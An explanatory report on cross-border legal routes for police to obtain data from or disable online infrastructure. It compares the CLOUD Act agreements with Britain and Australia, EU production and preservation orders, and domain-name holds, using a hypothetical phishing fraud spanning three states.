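# Evidence-access treaties and legal powers to disable online infrastructure

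## Two kinds of cross-border order

Police and courts often need information from an internet company in another country, such as the name behind an account or the text of a message. In other cases they need something shut down, such as a fake banking page or a server that spreads malicious software. The law uses different orders for these needs. A production order is a legal order requiring a company to hand over data it holds. A disabling measure is any order or official act that makes content, an address, an account or a machine stop working or become unreachable.

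States have built fast cross-border routes for production orders, notably the CLOUD Act agreements the United States made with Britain and Australia, and the European Union's European Production Orders. They have built fewer routes for disabling measures, and most are narrow. One recent example is Britain's suspension order, which requires a company to make an IP address or domain name unreachable for a set period.

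### Copying and stopping

To comply with a production order, company staff find the data and send a copy. The account stays open, the server keeps running, and the customer may notice nothing. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Budapest Convention, the 2001 treaty on cybercrime, presents the production order as a less intrusive alternative to search and seizure. Many providers are willing to help and want a legal basis mainly to protect themselves from liability. The order covers only existing data that the company possesses or controls, so a provider cannot be made to produce subscriber records it does not keep.

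A preservation order demands even less. It requires a company not to delete data while investigators prepare a request for it. The police receive nothing at that stage, and the Council of Europe allows for the company and legitimate users to keep using the data. Live interception also lets normal use continue, because the authorities record a copy of a message that still reaches its intended recipient.

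A disabling measure changes what the system does and may give investigators no information. It can also lose them evidence, because switching off a server erases any data held only in its working memory and alerts the suspect.

The word "seizure" obscures this difference. Seizing a paper ledger takes it away from its owner, but the owner of seized data may still have all of it, because the Council of Europe defines seizing data as either taking away the physical medium or making and keeping a copy. Investigators who only need evidence can copy the data and leave the original on the machine. To confiscate data, they copy it and then remove the original or block all access to it, for instance by encrypting it. The drafters were thinking of virus programs and child abuse images when they included this stronger form. Even then, the authorities do not destroy the data, since they may have to return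 it after the trial. Gathering evidence can also incidentally stop a machine, because police have to take the hardware if an unusual operating system makes copying impossible. A news report that police "seized a server" therefore does not establish whether the server is still running.

Domain names have the same problem. *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), a paper by technical staff at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, advises courts to specify what they want done. "Seize and take down" means the name stops leading anywhere. "Seize and post notice" sends visitors to a page announcing the seizure. "Seize and operate" sends them to a replacement server under the authorities' control, so the service may still seem to be running.

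### A fraud across three states

Suppose somebody rents a server from a hosting company in state B and leaves an automated program running on it. The program writes to people in state A, posing as their bank, and links to a page on a domain whose registry is in state C. When victims type in their passwords, the program empties their accounts. The police in A have plenty of evidence of the fraud but don't know who rented the server. If a court in A makes an order, A is the issuing state. The host state is where the company or machine that must act is located, so it is B for an order to the hosting company and C for an order to the registry.

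This fraud relies on several companies to reach its victims. The hosting company owns or manages the physical machine. Other computers find that machine by its IP address, a number from a block held by a network operator, which may be the hosting company or a larger supplier. Victims click on a domain name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into the IP address. A registrar registered that name for the customer, and a registry keeps the master list of names with the same ending, such as .com or .uk. The program may also use a platform, such as a social network or a messaging service, to find people to write to.

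| Who acts | What stops | What goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting company | The program, once the company switches the server off | Any copy that the customer runs with another host |
| Holder of the IP address | Traffic through that address | The program itself, which can return to the internet at a new address |
| Registrar | The domain name, with every page and email address that depends on it | The server and the program |
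| Registry | The same, whichever registrar handled the name | The server and the program |
| Platform | The account or post on that platform | Everything the program does elsewhere |

The usual way to disable a domain is to put it on "hold", which removes it from the list that DNS uses, so the name stops working on the public internet. According to *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* (2020), a guide from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a forum of governments, companies and civil society groups, the site stays accessible through its IP address, and the operator can reverse the hold if the request was a mistake. Deleting the domain can achieve less in the long run, because anyone may then register the name again, including a fraudster who had used it.

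A hold would help the victims in A because the link in the message would stop working. But the program would keep running, since it does not need its own domain name to send messages or to log in to a bank with a stolen password. Whoever controls it can also point a new domain name at the same server.

A hold can also disable far more than the abusive content. The same network's *DNS Level Action to Address Abuses* (2021) explains that registries and registrars cannot take down a single page, because they can act only on the whole domain name. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, an advisory on contract terms that took effect in April 2024, gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a five-day-old domain has no public website, only a fake login screen for a large bank, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, the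 fake page is on one franchisee's section of a car dealership's domain, which also carries the company's email and other franchisees' sites. The registrar leaves that domain active and tells the dealership to remove the page by a set date. ARTICLE 19 (2026), a group that campaigns for free expression, compares suspension to "damming a river to catch a few fish" and warns that governments use it to silence critics.

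The contract terms behind that advisory oblige registrars and registries for generic endings such as .com to act promptly on good evidence of phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses, whoever supplies it. The police in A might therefore get the name suspended just by reporting it, without an order. But the company judges the evidence itself, and the terms set no fixed deadline.

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network and ICANN would both often turn to whoever is closer to the abuse instead of acting on the domain name. The network advises trying the registrant or the hosting provider first. ICANN sees the registry as the best party mainly for large-scale threats, such as malicious software that generates streams of new domain names. In the fraud example, the hosting company in B is best placed to stop the program itself, but the police in A cannot reach it directly.

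### Territory and mutual legal assistance

State A can make the fraud a crime under its own law wherever the culprit is, and its courts can convict. Enforcement jurisdiction, a state's power to carry out its law by compulsion, is narrower. International law largely confines it to the state's own territory unless another state consents. Police from A may not enter a data centre in B and disconnect a server without B's consent. A negotiating draft of the United Nations cybercrime treaty explicitly denied parties any right to perform in another state's territory the functions that that state's law reserves for its own authorities. The search powers in the Budapest Convention have the same limit. Investigators who search one computer and find that it connects to a second may extend the search only if the second is also in their territory.

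Large companies complicate this, because staff in one country can often control machines in another. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) recounts, Microsoft did not dispute that it could fetch the emails from the United States, but argued that the statute did not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress then amended the statute to require providers to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The court still needs jurisdiction over the company, as the legal scholars Swire and Daskal stress. If the hosting company in B also had an office in A, the police in A would have a way to put pressure on it that they lack with a firm operating only in B.

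Domain names pose the reverse problem. When an authority in C orders its own registry to suspend a name, it acts entirely within its own country, but the name stops working worldwide. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Domains & Jurisdiction Program* paper notes that this can hurt registrants in other countries whose activities are fully legal where they live.

If A had no way to compel the company, it could ask for cooperation, but the law sometimes forbids the company to give it. A law that forbids a company to comply with a foreign order is called a blocking statute. The best-known example is the American ban on giving the content of communications to foreign governments. Swire and Daskal note that, unless an exception or a CLOUD Act agreement applies, the ban holds even when a foreign court has ordered disclosure in a case about a local crime and that country's own citizen.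 The ban does not cover other records, such as a subscriber's name.

The traditional way through is mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to take a legal step for it, usually under a treaty. If B were the United States and A wanted the content of an email account, the Congressional Research Service's account of the process would apply as follows:

1. The authorities in A send a request to the Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice, which checks that it is complete and in the right form.
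2. That office passes the request to the federal prosecutor for the district where the evidence is.
3. The prosecutor asks a federal court for a warrant or order.
4. The court checks the request against the treaty, American law and the US Constitution. For message content it generally needs probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime.
5. The company gives the data to the American government.
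6. The Office of International Affairs and the FBI review the data to limit what falls outside the request, and the remainder can then go to A.

A US presidential review group found in 2013 that requests under mutual legal assistance treaties took about 10 months on average. Without a treaty, a state's courts can send a letter rogatory, a request that the foreign court has no duty to answer. In 2018 the United States had mutual legal assistance treaties with more than 60 countries, fewer than half of the world's countries.

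The 10-month average is old, but judicial authorities still complain about delays. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed them about their experience in 2024 for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). About 73% put the length of the procedure among their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, and 38% named the lack of timely answers in urgent cases. The survey received only 63 responses, but they covered all 27 member states.

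Delay does more harm when the order is to disable a server than when it is to obtain evidence. A preservation order can keep evidence safe while the host state's offices and courts process the request, which is the reason the Council of Europe gives for requiring states to have preservation powers. But a preservation order does not stop a running fraud. During a 10-month wait, the program could keep emptying accounts even though the server's records were preserved.

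### Four questions for any instrument

What a legal instrument is worth to the police in A depends on four things.

1. **Who is ordered to act?** An order to the hosting company in B can stop the program, while an order to the registry in C can stop only the name.
2. **What must they do?** Keeping the server's data intact, copying it for the police and switching the server off are separate duties. An order that only uses the word "seize" may leave the company guessing.
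3. **How fast must they do it?** A deadline in the text is only part of the answer. The ICANN staff who wrote the *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* warn that a company may delay if it cannot verify that a foreign order is genuine.
4. **What follows refusal?** A court in A can fine the hosting company, but if the company has no money or staff in A, collecting the fine will probably take B's help. Some instruments permit a company to comply without adding any penalty of their own. Under a CLOUD Act agreement, as Swire and Daskal explain, any penalty for refusing a foreign government's request has to come from that government's own law.

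## The CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act agreements exist because American law bars American companies from giving message content to foreign governments. These companies hold much of the world's email and messages, so the ban affects cases that have little to do with the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the Act, acknowledges that in many requests the only link to the United States was that an American company held the evidence.

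Going through the American courts was slow. According to InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, requests from Australia could take up to 24 months. *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026) puts Canada's waits at roughly three to six months and cites a 2021 audit that blamed chronic understaffing and outdated systems at the Justice Department. Richard Salgado, a former federal prosecutor who spent 13 years as Google's director of law enforcement and information security, argues that the delays also tempted foreign governments to act alone, for instance by making American companies store data locally or weaken their security. Congress wanted to reduce the incentive for such measures as well as speed up investigations.

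Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018. One part settled the dispute over Microsoft's emails in Dublin. The other lets the US government make agreements with other countries under which companies in each country may respond directly to orders from the other. To allow this, Congress wrote exceptions into the three American statutes that restrict disclosure of stored messages, live messages and records of who contacted whom. Only Britain and Australia have such agreements so far. Britain's took effect on 3 October 2022. Australia's followed on 30 January 2024, according to the Australian Government's official notice of commencement, *Data Access Agreement* (2024).

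### Which governments qualify

The conditions are in section 2523 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. The US Attorney General, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, must certify to Congress that the other country's law gives "robust substantive and procedural protections for privacy and civil liberties". The Attorney General has to consider whether the country:

- has adequate laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, which it can show by belonging to the Budapest Convention
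- respects the rule of law and human rights, including fair trials and free expression
- has clear rules and effective oversight for the agencies that will ask for data
- supports the free flow of information and an open internet.

The Justice Department does not expect a partner's standards to match American ones exactly. The partner must also adopt procedures to limit what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans.

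Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution. Nobody can challenge the certification in court. The Attorney General must review the certification every five years. Without renewal, the agreement no longer meets the Act's requirements and American companies lose their permission to comply.

Another condition is that an agreement cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data or prevent them from decrypting it. The Justice Department calls this "encryption neutral" because each country can still order decryption under its own law. Britain's agreement later came into question after it reportedly used this freedom against Apple.

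### What an order must contain

An order has to seek information about serious crime, but Congress didn't define "serious." The British agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice as *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, and the Australian agreement both set the threshold at an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Whether an offence qualifies depends on the law of the country making the order. Fraud carries up to 10 years in Britain, so the fake-bank scheme described earlier would meet the test there.

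The order must identify a specific person, account, address or device, which rules out bulk collection. It needs a reasonable justification based on credible facts, but section 2523 does not require probable cause, the standard American courts generally apply to message content. A judge or another independent authority must be able to review the order before or during its enforcement. Orders for live interception need a fixed time limit, and investigators may use them only if a less intrusive method could not reasonably get the same information.

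The agreements also limit whose data a government may seek. Britain and Australia may not intentionally target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies incorporated in the United States, or anyone who is in the country. They also may not target a foreigner to get information about any of them. Australia got matching protection for its own citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. American orders may not target people in Britain, but British citizens living abroad don't have this protection.

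These limits could cause trouble in the fraud example. Suppose state A is Britain, the hosting company in state B is American, and the police still don't know who rented the server. If the customer is an American, or a foreigner living in Texas, the police cannot use the agreement to get the server's contents and would need mutual legal assistance.

Both agreements have a looser rule for subscriber information. The police can ask the hosting company for the customer's name, address, payment details and session times when investigating any crime, serious or not, and the ban on targeting Americans does not apply. They could therefore identify the customer first, then choose the right legal route for obtaining the contents.

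### The free-speech condition

Section 2523 also forbids foreign governments to use orders to infringe freedom of speech. That is vague, but in letters attached to the Australian agreement, the United States listed types of Australian prosecution that may raise free-speech concerns, such as those for defamation, racial vilification and advocating terrorism, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia*. Australian prosecutors need American permission before using data from an American company as evidence in these cases. Britain and Australia have a similar veto over the use of data from their companies in American death penalty cases.

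The American list includes failing to remove, or to stop hosting, "abhorrent violent material". This is the only part of either agreement that deals with removing content, and it works against removal, because it lets the United States veto the use of American data to prosecute those who leave such material up. The United States gave Australia no help in getting the material taken down.

### Permission to comply

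Under both agreements, the legal effect of an order "derives solely from the law of the Issuing Party". When a British order reaches an American company, the agreement removes the American ban on complying but adds no duty to comply. The Justice Department's white paper explains that neither government has to make its companies obey the other's orders. An agreement also does not prove that the foreign government has jurisdiction over the company.

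If an American company ignored a British order, Britain could not use the agreement to have an American court enforce it. Any penalty would have to come from British law, and a small hosting company operating only in the United States would have little reason to fear one. Britain could then fall back on mutual legal assistance. In *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, Salgado (2025) considers such assistance still necessary because some companies may decline to comply with an order.

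Britain compels companies under two main statutes. The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019 lets a judge order a company abroad to produce stored data. When Britain and the United States signed their agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) said this Act had facilitated it. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers interception. Australia created its own version, the international production order, in a schedule to its Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979. The Australian Government (2022) made regulations designating its agreement with the United States as one under which its authorities can use these orders.

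### From a British judge to an American company

A British order reaches an American company in five steps:

1. For stored data, investigators ask a judge for an overseas production order. For live interception, a minister issues a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge who oversees surveillance, normally has to approve it first.
2. The investigators pass the order to the Investigatory Powers Unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. As The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported, British police officers cannot send requests to American companies themselves.
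3. The unit checks that the order complies with the agreement, including the three-year threshold and the targeting limits, and certifies this in writing.
4. The unit sends the order and the certificate straight to the company, with a contact for questions. If the target is neither British nor in Britain, the unit normally also has to notify the country where the target is, unless that would harm security, the investigation or human rights.
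5. The company sends the data to the unit or objects. If the unit does not resolve the objection, the company can take it to the US Justice Department, which can decide that the agreement does not cover the order.

No American prosecutor or judge has to approve a British order under the agreement, which removes most of the steps in a mutual legal assistance request. The company receiving the order can also be more confident that it is genuine, because every such order comes with a certificate from the same office.

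The company does have to take a lot on trust. The U.S. Department of Justice's guide *Resources for Providers Receiving Legal Process Subject to a CLOUD Act Agreement* covers orders that do not name the crime under investigation. It says the foreign government's designated office is responsible for checking that the crime is serious enough. A company can still object if it has information that the office lacks, for example that the account belongs to someone living in the United States.

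Neither agreement sets a deadline for handing over data, so any deadline comes from the order and the law behind it. The governments cannot take a dispute about either agreement to a court or any other outside body. Under the British agreement, if the two governments can't settle a disagreement, either can declare that the agreement no longer covers a category of orders.

### No power to stop anything

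The British agreement defines an order as a legal instrument "requiring the disclosure or production" of data, whether for stored or live communications. The Australian definition is almost identical. A government can also require a company to confirm that records are authentic, or send it a preservation order. Britain and the United States plan to limit preservation to 90 days, with one 90-day extension.

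Neither agreement provides for an order to delete a file, suspend an account, disconnect a server or hand over a machine. Both use the word "delete" only in the rules on how governments handle the data they receive. Britain, for instance, must "segregate, seal, or delete" material that turns out to be irrelevant, which leaves the company's original data in place.

The agreements are still useful before a crime has happened. Their permitted purposes include preventing and detecting serious crime, as a British minister pointed out in a statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2023). Investigators can therefore seek data without planning a prosecution, and live interception lets them follow a plot as it develops.

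In the fraud example, British police could intercept the program's messages as it sent them, work out who was falling for the fake page, and warn those people's banks, which might save the victims a lot of money. But the program would keep running and writing to new people. To stop it, the police would have to persuade the hosting company to switch off the server voluntarily, or ask the American authorities for help. The company could switch off the server without a CLOUD Act agreement, because the American ban only covers disclosing data.

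Australian police can obtain warrants to disrupt data under a separate domestic power, but they cannot use the agreement with the United States to make a company carry one out.

### Use of the British agreement

The Justice Department sent Congress its first report on the British agreement when it renewed its certification of Britain in late 2024. Salgado's 2025 article gives the report's figures, which cover roughly the agreement's first two years.

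| Direction | Type of order | Number to October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain to American companies | Under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly live interception | 20,105 |
| Britain to American companies | Overseas production orders for stored data | 37 |
| United States to British companies | Stored data | 62 |
| United States to British companies | Other | 1 |

Britain sent about 320 times as many orders as the United States, partly because few British companies have customers around the world. Most of the British companies that the United States could send orders to are phone companies serving people in Britain, whom American orders are not allowed to target.

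Governments presented the agreement largely as a faster alternative to mutual legal assistance, but at most 37 of Britain's 20,142 orders could have gone through that process, because a foreign government cannot use it to have an American company wiretapped. Britain also kept sending mutual legal assistance requests at the same rate as before. These figures are weak evidence that the agreement sped up ordinary evidence-gathering, and much better evidence that it gave Britain a new power to intercept messages on American services with the companies' help.

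The Home Office calls the agreement's impact "transformative". According to the British figures in the report, it contributed directly to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024 and to the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of illegal drugs. It also helped identify 41 threats to life and 100 threats of harm, which suggests that preventing harm is a real part of its use. Salgado complains that the Justice Department did not say what share of the orders produced anything useful or what types of crime they concerned. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether 20,000 orders were a good use of such an intrusive power.

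American investigators had a different problem, which was that some British companies were reluctant to comply because they feared liability under British data protection law, even though the agreement was supposed to remove that risk. These companies could delay because the agreement permits them to comply but does not require it. The Justice Department complained that the British government had done little to tell companies that they were allowed to answer. Britain was considering a change to its data protection law to remove any doubt.

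### The agreements in 2026

Both agreements remain in place, but the British one has faced a serious dispute. In November 2024 the Justice Department certified again that British law protected privacy well enough. A few months later, news reports revealed that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give the government a way to read encrypted iCloud data. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, called the demand an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights. Two Democratic lawmakers, Alex Padilla and Zoe Lofgren, asked the Attorney General to re-examine the certification.

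Britain issued the order to Apple under its own law, and the agreement neither authorised nor prohibited it. But if Apple had complied, Britain could have used the agreement to obtain the newly readable data. Salgado testified at a House subcommittee hearing on the affair in June 2025. In the Senate, Wyden proposed the Global Trust in American Online Services Act, which would change the requirements for all such agreements. Salgado wrote in August 2026 that the issue still seemed active.

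Australia's certification should be due for its first five-year review around now. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of official documents, *CLOUD Act Resources*, dates the supporting materials sent to Congress to 22 December 2021. Each agreement also has a five-year term that began the day it took effect, and the two governments can extend it. Britain's first term ends in October 2027 and Australia's in January 2029.

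Canada began formal talks with the United States in 2022 but had no agreement as of August 2026. Much now depends on Bill C-22, a Canadian surveillance bill that would let the government require companies to build in ways for it to access data. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Canadian Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 on 3 December 2026 and returned it to the House of Commons with modest amendments. Senators had first voted 49 to 13 against a proposal to stop the government from using those powers to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption.

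Observers disagree about what the bill would do to the talks. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, argued in the lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026) that the bill would bring an agreement closer, and warned that the FBI could then carry out live surveillance in Canada. Salgado thinks the bill could sink an agreement, because American officials treat the forced weakening of American products as a threat to national security. Salgado has the better evidence. Congress can block an agreement, and senior members wrote to Canada's public safety minister in May 2026 to say that the bill jeopardised Canada's chances.

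The European Union opened talks with the United States in September 2019, and the two sides announced in March 2023 that the talks would resume. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a policy paper from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that events in 2026 had frozen the negotiations and hardened positions on both sides.

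## EU production and preservation orders

The European Union has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, but it has built a stronger system among its own members. Since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state has been able to send a binding order for data directly to a company in another. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) creates two types of order, the European Production Order and the European Preservation Order. It applies in every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice law.

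More than half of criminal investigations in the EU include a request for electronic evidence from another country, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2025). Before August, investigators mostly had to ask the other country's authorities, often with a European Investigation Order, an EU form for requesting evidence. The European Parliament and Council considered this too slow for data that people can quickly delete. Many investigators already asked companies directly, but the companies could refuse.

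### An addressee in the EU

A companion law, Directive 2023/1544, requires companies that offer services in the EU to name an addressee there to receive orders, according to *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the official EUR-Lex summary of both laws. A company established in the EU designates one of its own offices, while a company from outside appoints a legal representative.

The host state for these orders is the country where the addressee is, which the Regulation calls the "enforcing State". The servers may be in another country, even one outside the EU. Ireland will be the host state for many orders because it is a hub for large technology companies (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026).

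A company counts as offering services in the EU if people there can use the service and the company has a substantial connection to at least one member state. An office, a large number of users, or marketing aimed at a member state, for instance in its language or through its app store, is enough to establish that connection. A website that people in the EU can open isn't enough by itself. The rules would therefore not cover a hosting company with no office, few customers and no marketing in the EU, and a careful fraudster could rent a server from one.

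### Who can order what

The conditions depend on how sensitive the data is.

| Data | Who can issue or approve the order | Which crimes | Does the host state get notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber data, such as a name, address and payment details | Judge or prosecutor | Any | No |
| IP addresses and connection times, if investigators want them only to identify a user | Judge or prosecutor | Any | No |
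| Other traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when | Judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions | Yes, unless the case is local |
| Content, such as messages and files | Judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions | Yes, unless the case is local |

Police can write an order if their national law lets them order evidence, but someone in the second column must approve it. In an emergency, they may send an order for subscriber or identification data before it is approved, but they must get approval within 48 hours. If they don't, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. A judge must always approve orders for content beforehand.

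The three-year threshold matches the one in the American agreements with Britain and Australia. The exceptions cover terrorism, as well as payment fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse offences that involve a computer system. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that evidence of online crime often exists only in electronic form, and that some of these crimes do little harm to each victim but a lot in total. The payment fraud exception would probably cover the fake-bank fraud even in a country where the maximum sentence is under three years.

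The issuing authority also has to find the order necessary and proportionate, and its national law must allow a similar order in a domestic case. The crime must already have happened, so investigators cannot use a European Production Order purely to prevent one. The company must already have the data when the order arrives. This rules out live interception, which accounts for most of Britain's orders to American companies.

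### From a German prosecutor to an Irish host

Suppose state A in the fraud example is Germany, and the hosting company's addressee is in Ireland. The investigation could go as follows:

1. A German prosecutor orders the company to produce the name, payment details and login addresses of the customer who rents the server. The Irish authorities get no notice.
2. The company secures the data and sends it to Germany within 10 days.
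3. The police now want the server's contents, so they go to a German judge. The order goes to the company, with a copy to the Irish authority unless the case is local to Germany.
4. If the Irish authority gets a copy, it has 10 days to refuse. The company keeps the data safe but does not send it yet.
5. If the Irish authority clears the order early, the company sends the data as soon as possible. If the authority stays silent, the company sends it at the end of the 10 days.

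A case is local if there are reasonable grounds to believe both that the crime took place in Germany and that the customer lives there. What the police learn from the first order may therefore determine whether they must notify the Irish authorities of the next one. If the customer is a real person living in Munich, the police can get the server's contents without notification, but they will probably have to notify the Irish authorities if the customer gave a false name, as fraudsters often do.

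The two orders would take up to 20 days, plus the time to prepare them in Germany. That is much faster than mutual legal assistance, but the program could keep running during that time.

In an emergency, the company has only eight hours to send the data. The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, including one caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. Losing money from a bank account probably doesn't count. When the eight-hour deadline applies, the company sends the data without waiting for the host state, which then has 96 hours to object. If it objects, the issuing authority must delete the data, restrict its use or follow the host state's conditions.

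### When the host state can refuse

A host state that receives notice may refuse a production order on four grounds:

- Its law protects the data through an immunity or privilege, such as lawyer-client confidentiality, or through rules on press freedom.
- There is specific, objective evidence that the order would clearly breach a fundamental right. This ground is for exceptional situations.
- The order would breach the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence.
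- The conduct is not a crime in the host state. This ground is unavailable if the offence belongs to one of the categories in an annex and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state.

The host state must talk to the issuing authority before refusing an order. It can object to only some of the data or set conditions on its use. If it refuses outright, the issuing authority has to withdraw the order.

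Because an order goes ahead unless the host state objects, these safeguards depend on that state having enough staff to read the notices. Ireland could receive them from 25 other countries. An authority with a backlog might not review an order in time to object.

If the host state gets no notice, the company is the only party outside the issuing state that can check the order before handing over the data. It has little information for this check, because the certificate it receives omits the summary of the case and the reasons for considering the order proportionate. The company may notice that an account belongs to a journalist but can hardly judge whether the investigation justifies the request. Sachoulidou (2024), in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters*, criticizes this shift of law enforcement tasks to private companies. The European Parliament and Council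 made the issuing authority, rather than the company, responsible for an order's legality, which protects companies more than it protects their customers. Customers can challenge the order in the issuing state's courts, but the authorities may delay telling them about it.

### When a company refuses

A company may point out that an order is incomplete or contains an obvious error. The issuing authority then has five days to respond, and the company need not hand over the data until it gets the correction. A company is also excused if compliance is impossible, for instance because it lawfully deleted the data before the order arrived.

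If the German authorities reject the company's reasons, they can ask the Irish authority to enforce the order. The Irish authority has five working days to decide whether to recognise the order, and it can refuse only on a short list of grounds. If it recognises the order, it formally requires the company to comply. If the company still refuses after the Irish authority has confirmed that the order is enforceable, the authority must fine the company.

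Enforcement is the biggest difference from the CLOUD Act agreements, which leave it to the country making the order. Every EU state bound by the Regulation must allow fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, which would be €100,000 for a small host with a turnover of €5 million. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *eEvidence-Richtlinie* (2026) that the company and its EU addressee are each liable for the whole fine, and that national laws may set higher penalties.

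An EU order for message content may conflict with the American ban on giving it to foreign governments. An American company can object within 10 days, but the data being stored in the United States is not enough reason. If the issuing authority wants to maintain the order, a court in its own country has to review it. The court weighs the interests behind the American law, each country's connection to the case, the need for the evidence and the penalties the company might face.

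The court can uphold the order even if it finds a conflict, and the company must then break one country's law or the other's. The Regulation sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the company doesn't have to hand over the data in the meantime. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove the conflict, but negotiations are on hold.

### Registries, registrars and IP addresses

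The Regulation covers three groups of service providers. The first provides electronic communications services, such as internet access, email and messaging. The second provides "internet domain name and IP numbering services" and includes registries, registrars, companies that assign IP addresses, and privacy services that hide a domain owner's name. The third provides online services that let users communicate with each other or that store or process data for them, such as social networks, marketplaces and hosting.

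The definition therefore covers every type of company that could disable part of the fake-bank fraud, from the hosting company to the registry. German investigators can send binding orders to any of these companies that meet the other conditions.

But those orders can only require them to produce or preserve data. The Regulation gives no power to make a registry suspend a name, an address holder cut off an IP address, or a hosting company stop a program. A registrar would have to tell the German prosecutor within 10 days who registered the fake bank's domain, but it could leave the domain working.

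The European Parliament and Council said they included domain and IP address companies because these companies' records can identify the people behind malicious websites and the owners of hijacked sites. They treated the companies as sources of evidence. The EU also has a removal order with a one-hour deadline, but it is in a different law and covers only terrorist content.

A production order doesn't let the police take over the server either. The definition of subscriber data excludes passwords the customer chose, so the police cannot get them with the simplest type of order. If they found a password among the server's files, they would still need another legal power to log in and stop the program.

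The definition also leaves out financial services, which matters for fraud. The German police cannot use a European Production Order to find out from a bank in another member state who received the stolen money. They would need another route, such as the European Investigation Order.

### What preservation does to a running server

A European Preservation Order is easier to get than a production order for content. A judge or prosecutor can issue one for any crime and any type of data, without notifying the host state. The company must keep the data for 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a production order, a European Investigation Order or a mutual legal assistance request for the data, the company must keep the data for as long as necessary to hand it over.

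A preservation order is meant to prevent the "removal, deletion or alteration" of data. The word "alteration" might seem to require stopping the server, because running programs constantly change the files on it. If it does, police could use preservation orders to shut down servers quickly.

That reading doesn't fit the rest of the Regulation. The order covers only data the company holds when the order arrives. The company can protect that data by copying it, which hosting companies can often do while a server is running. The order does not require the company to lock the customer out or stop the program. The company must also keep the order secret, and a sudden shutdown might alert the customer.

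The fraudulent program would therefore keep running after the company made its copy. If it stole from someone the next day, the records of that theft would be new data, which the original order does not cover. The company could let its system delete those records on the usual schedule unless the police obtained another preservation order. An order might incidentally stop a server if the company had to turn off an old machine to copy it, but the company could then restart it.

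The hosting company can still stop the program under its own contract with the customer. A preservation order only requires the company to save the data before wiping the server. Stopping the program would carry some legal risk, however, because the Regulation protects companies from liability only for harm that results exclusively from following an order in good faith. Since neither type of order requires a shutdown, that protection probably would not apply if the company switched off an innocent customer's server by mistake.

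### Implementation in 2026

The Regulation applies directly, but parts of the system need national laws. Each country has to choose its competent authorities and set its fines, and the Directive on addressees takes full effect only once countries write it into their own law, which they had to do by 18 February 2026. In March, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 26 participating countries, including Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, for not reporting that they had done so completely (*Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, 2026). The other four were Croatia, Germany, Italy and Slovakia.

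The Commission gave the 22 countries two months to reply. Lithuania was on the list even though Bird & Bird had counted it among the countries with a law in February, so being listed did not necessarily mean that a country had done nothing. Germany only just avoided the list, as its law was published on 12 March, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026), an article on a legal technology site.

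The delays could weaken what is supposed to be the system's main strength, its power to make companies comply. A hosting company must answer an order whether or not its country has passed the necessary laws. But if that country has not set any fines, its authority may have no penalty to impose on a company that refuses.

Companies also had practical problems. EuroISPA (2026), an association of European internet service providers, complained in June that the online tool for registering an addressee had arrived after the February deadline and worked only in countries that had finished their laws. It also criticised a 25 MB limit on files that companies send through the official IT system. Even a small rented server usually has a disk about a thousand times that size. The limit is only an inconvenience, because the Regulation lets companies send large files by other secure means if they log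 the transfer.

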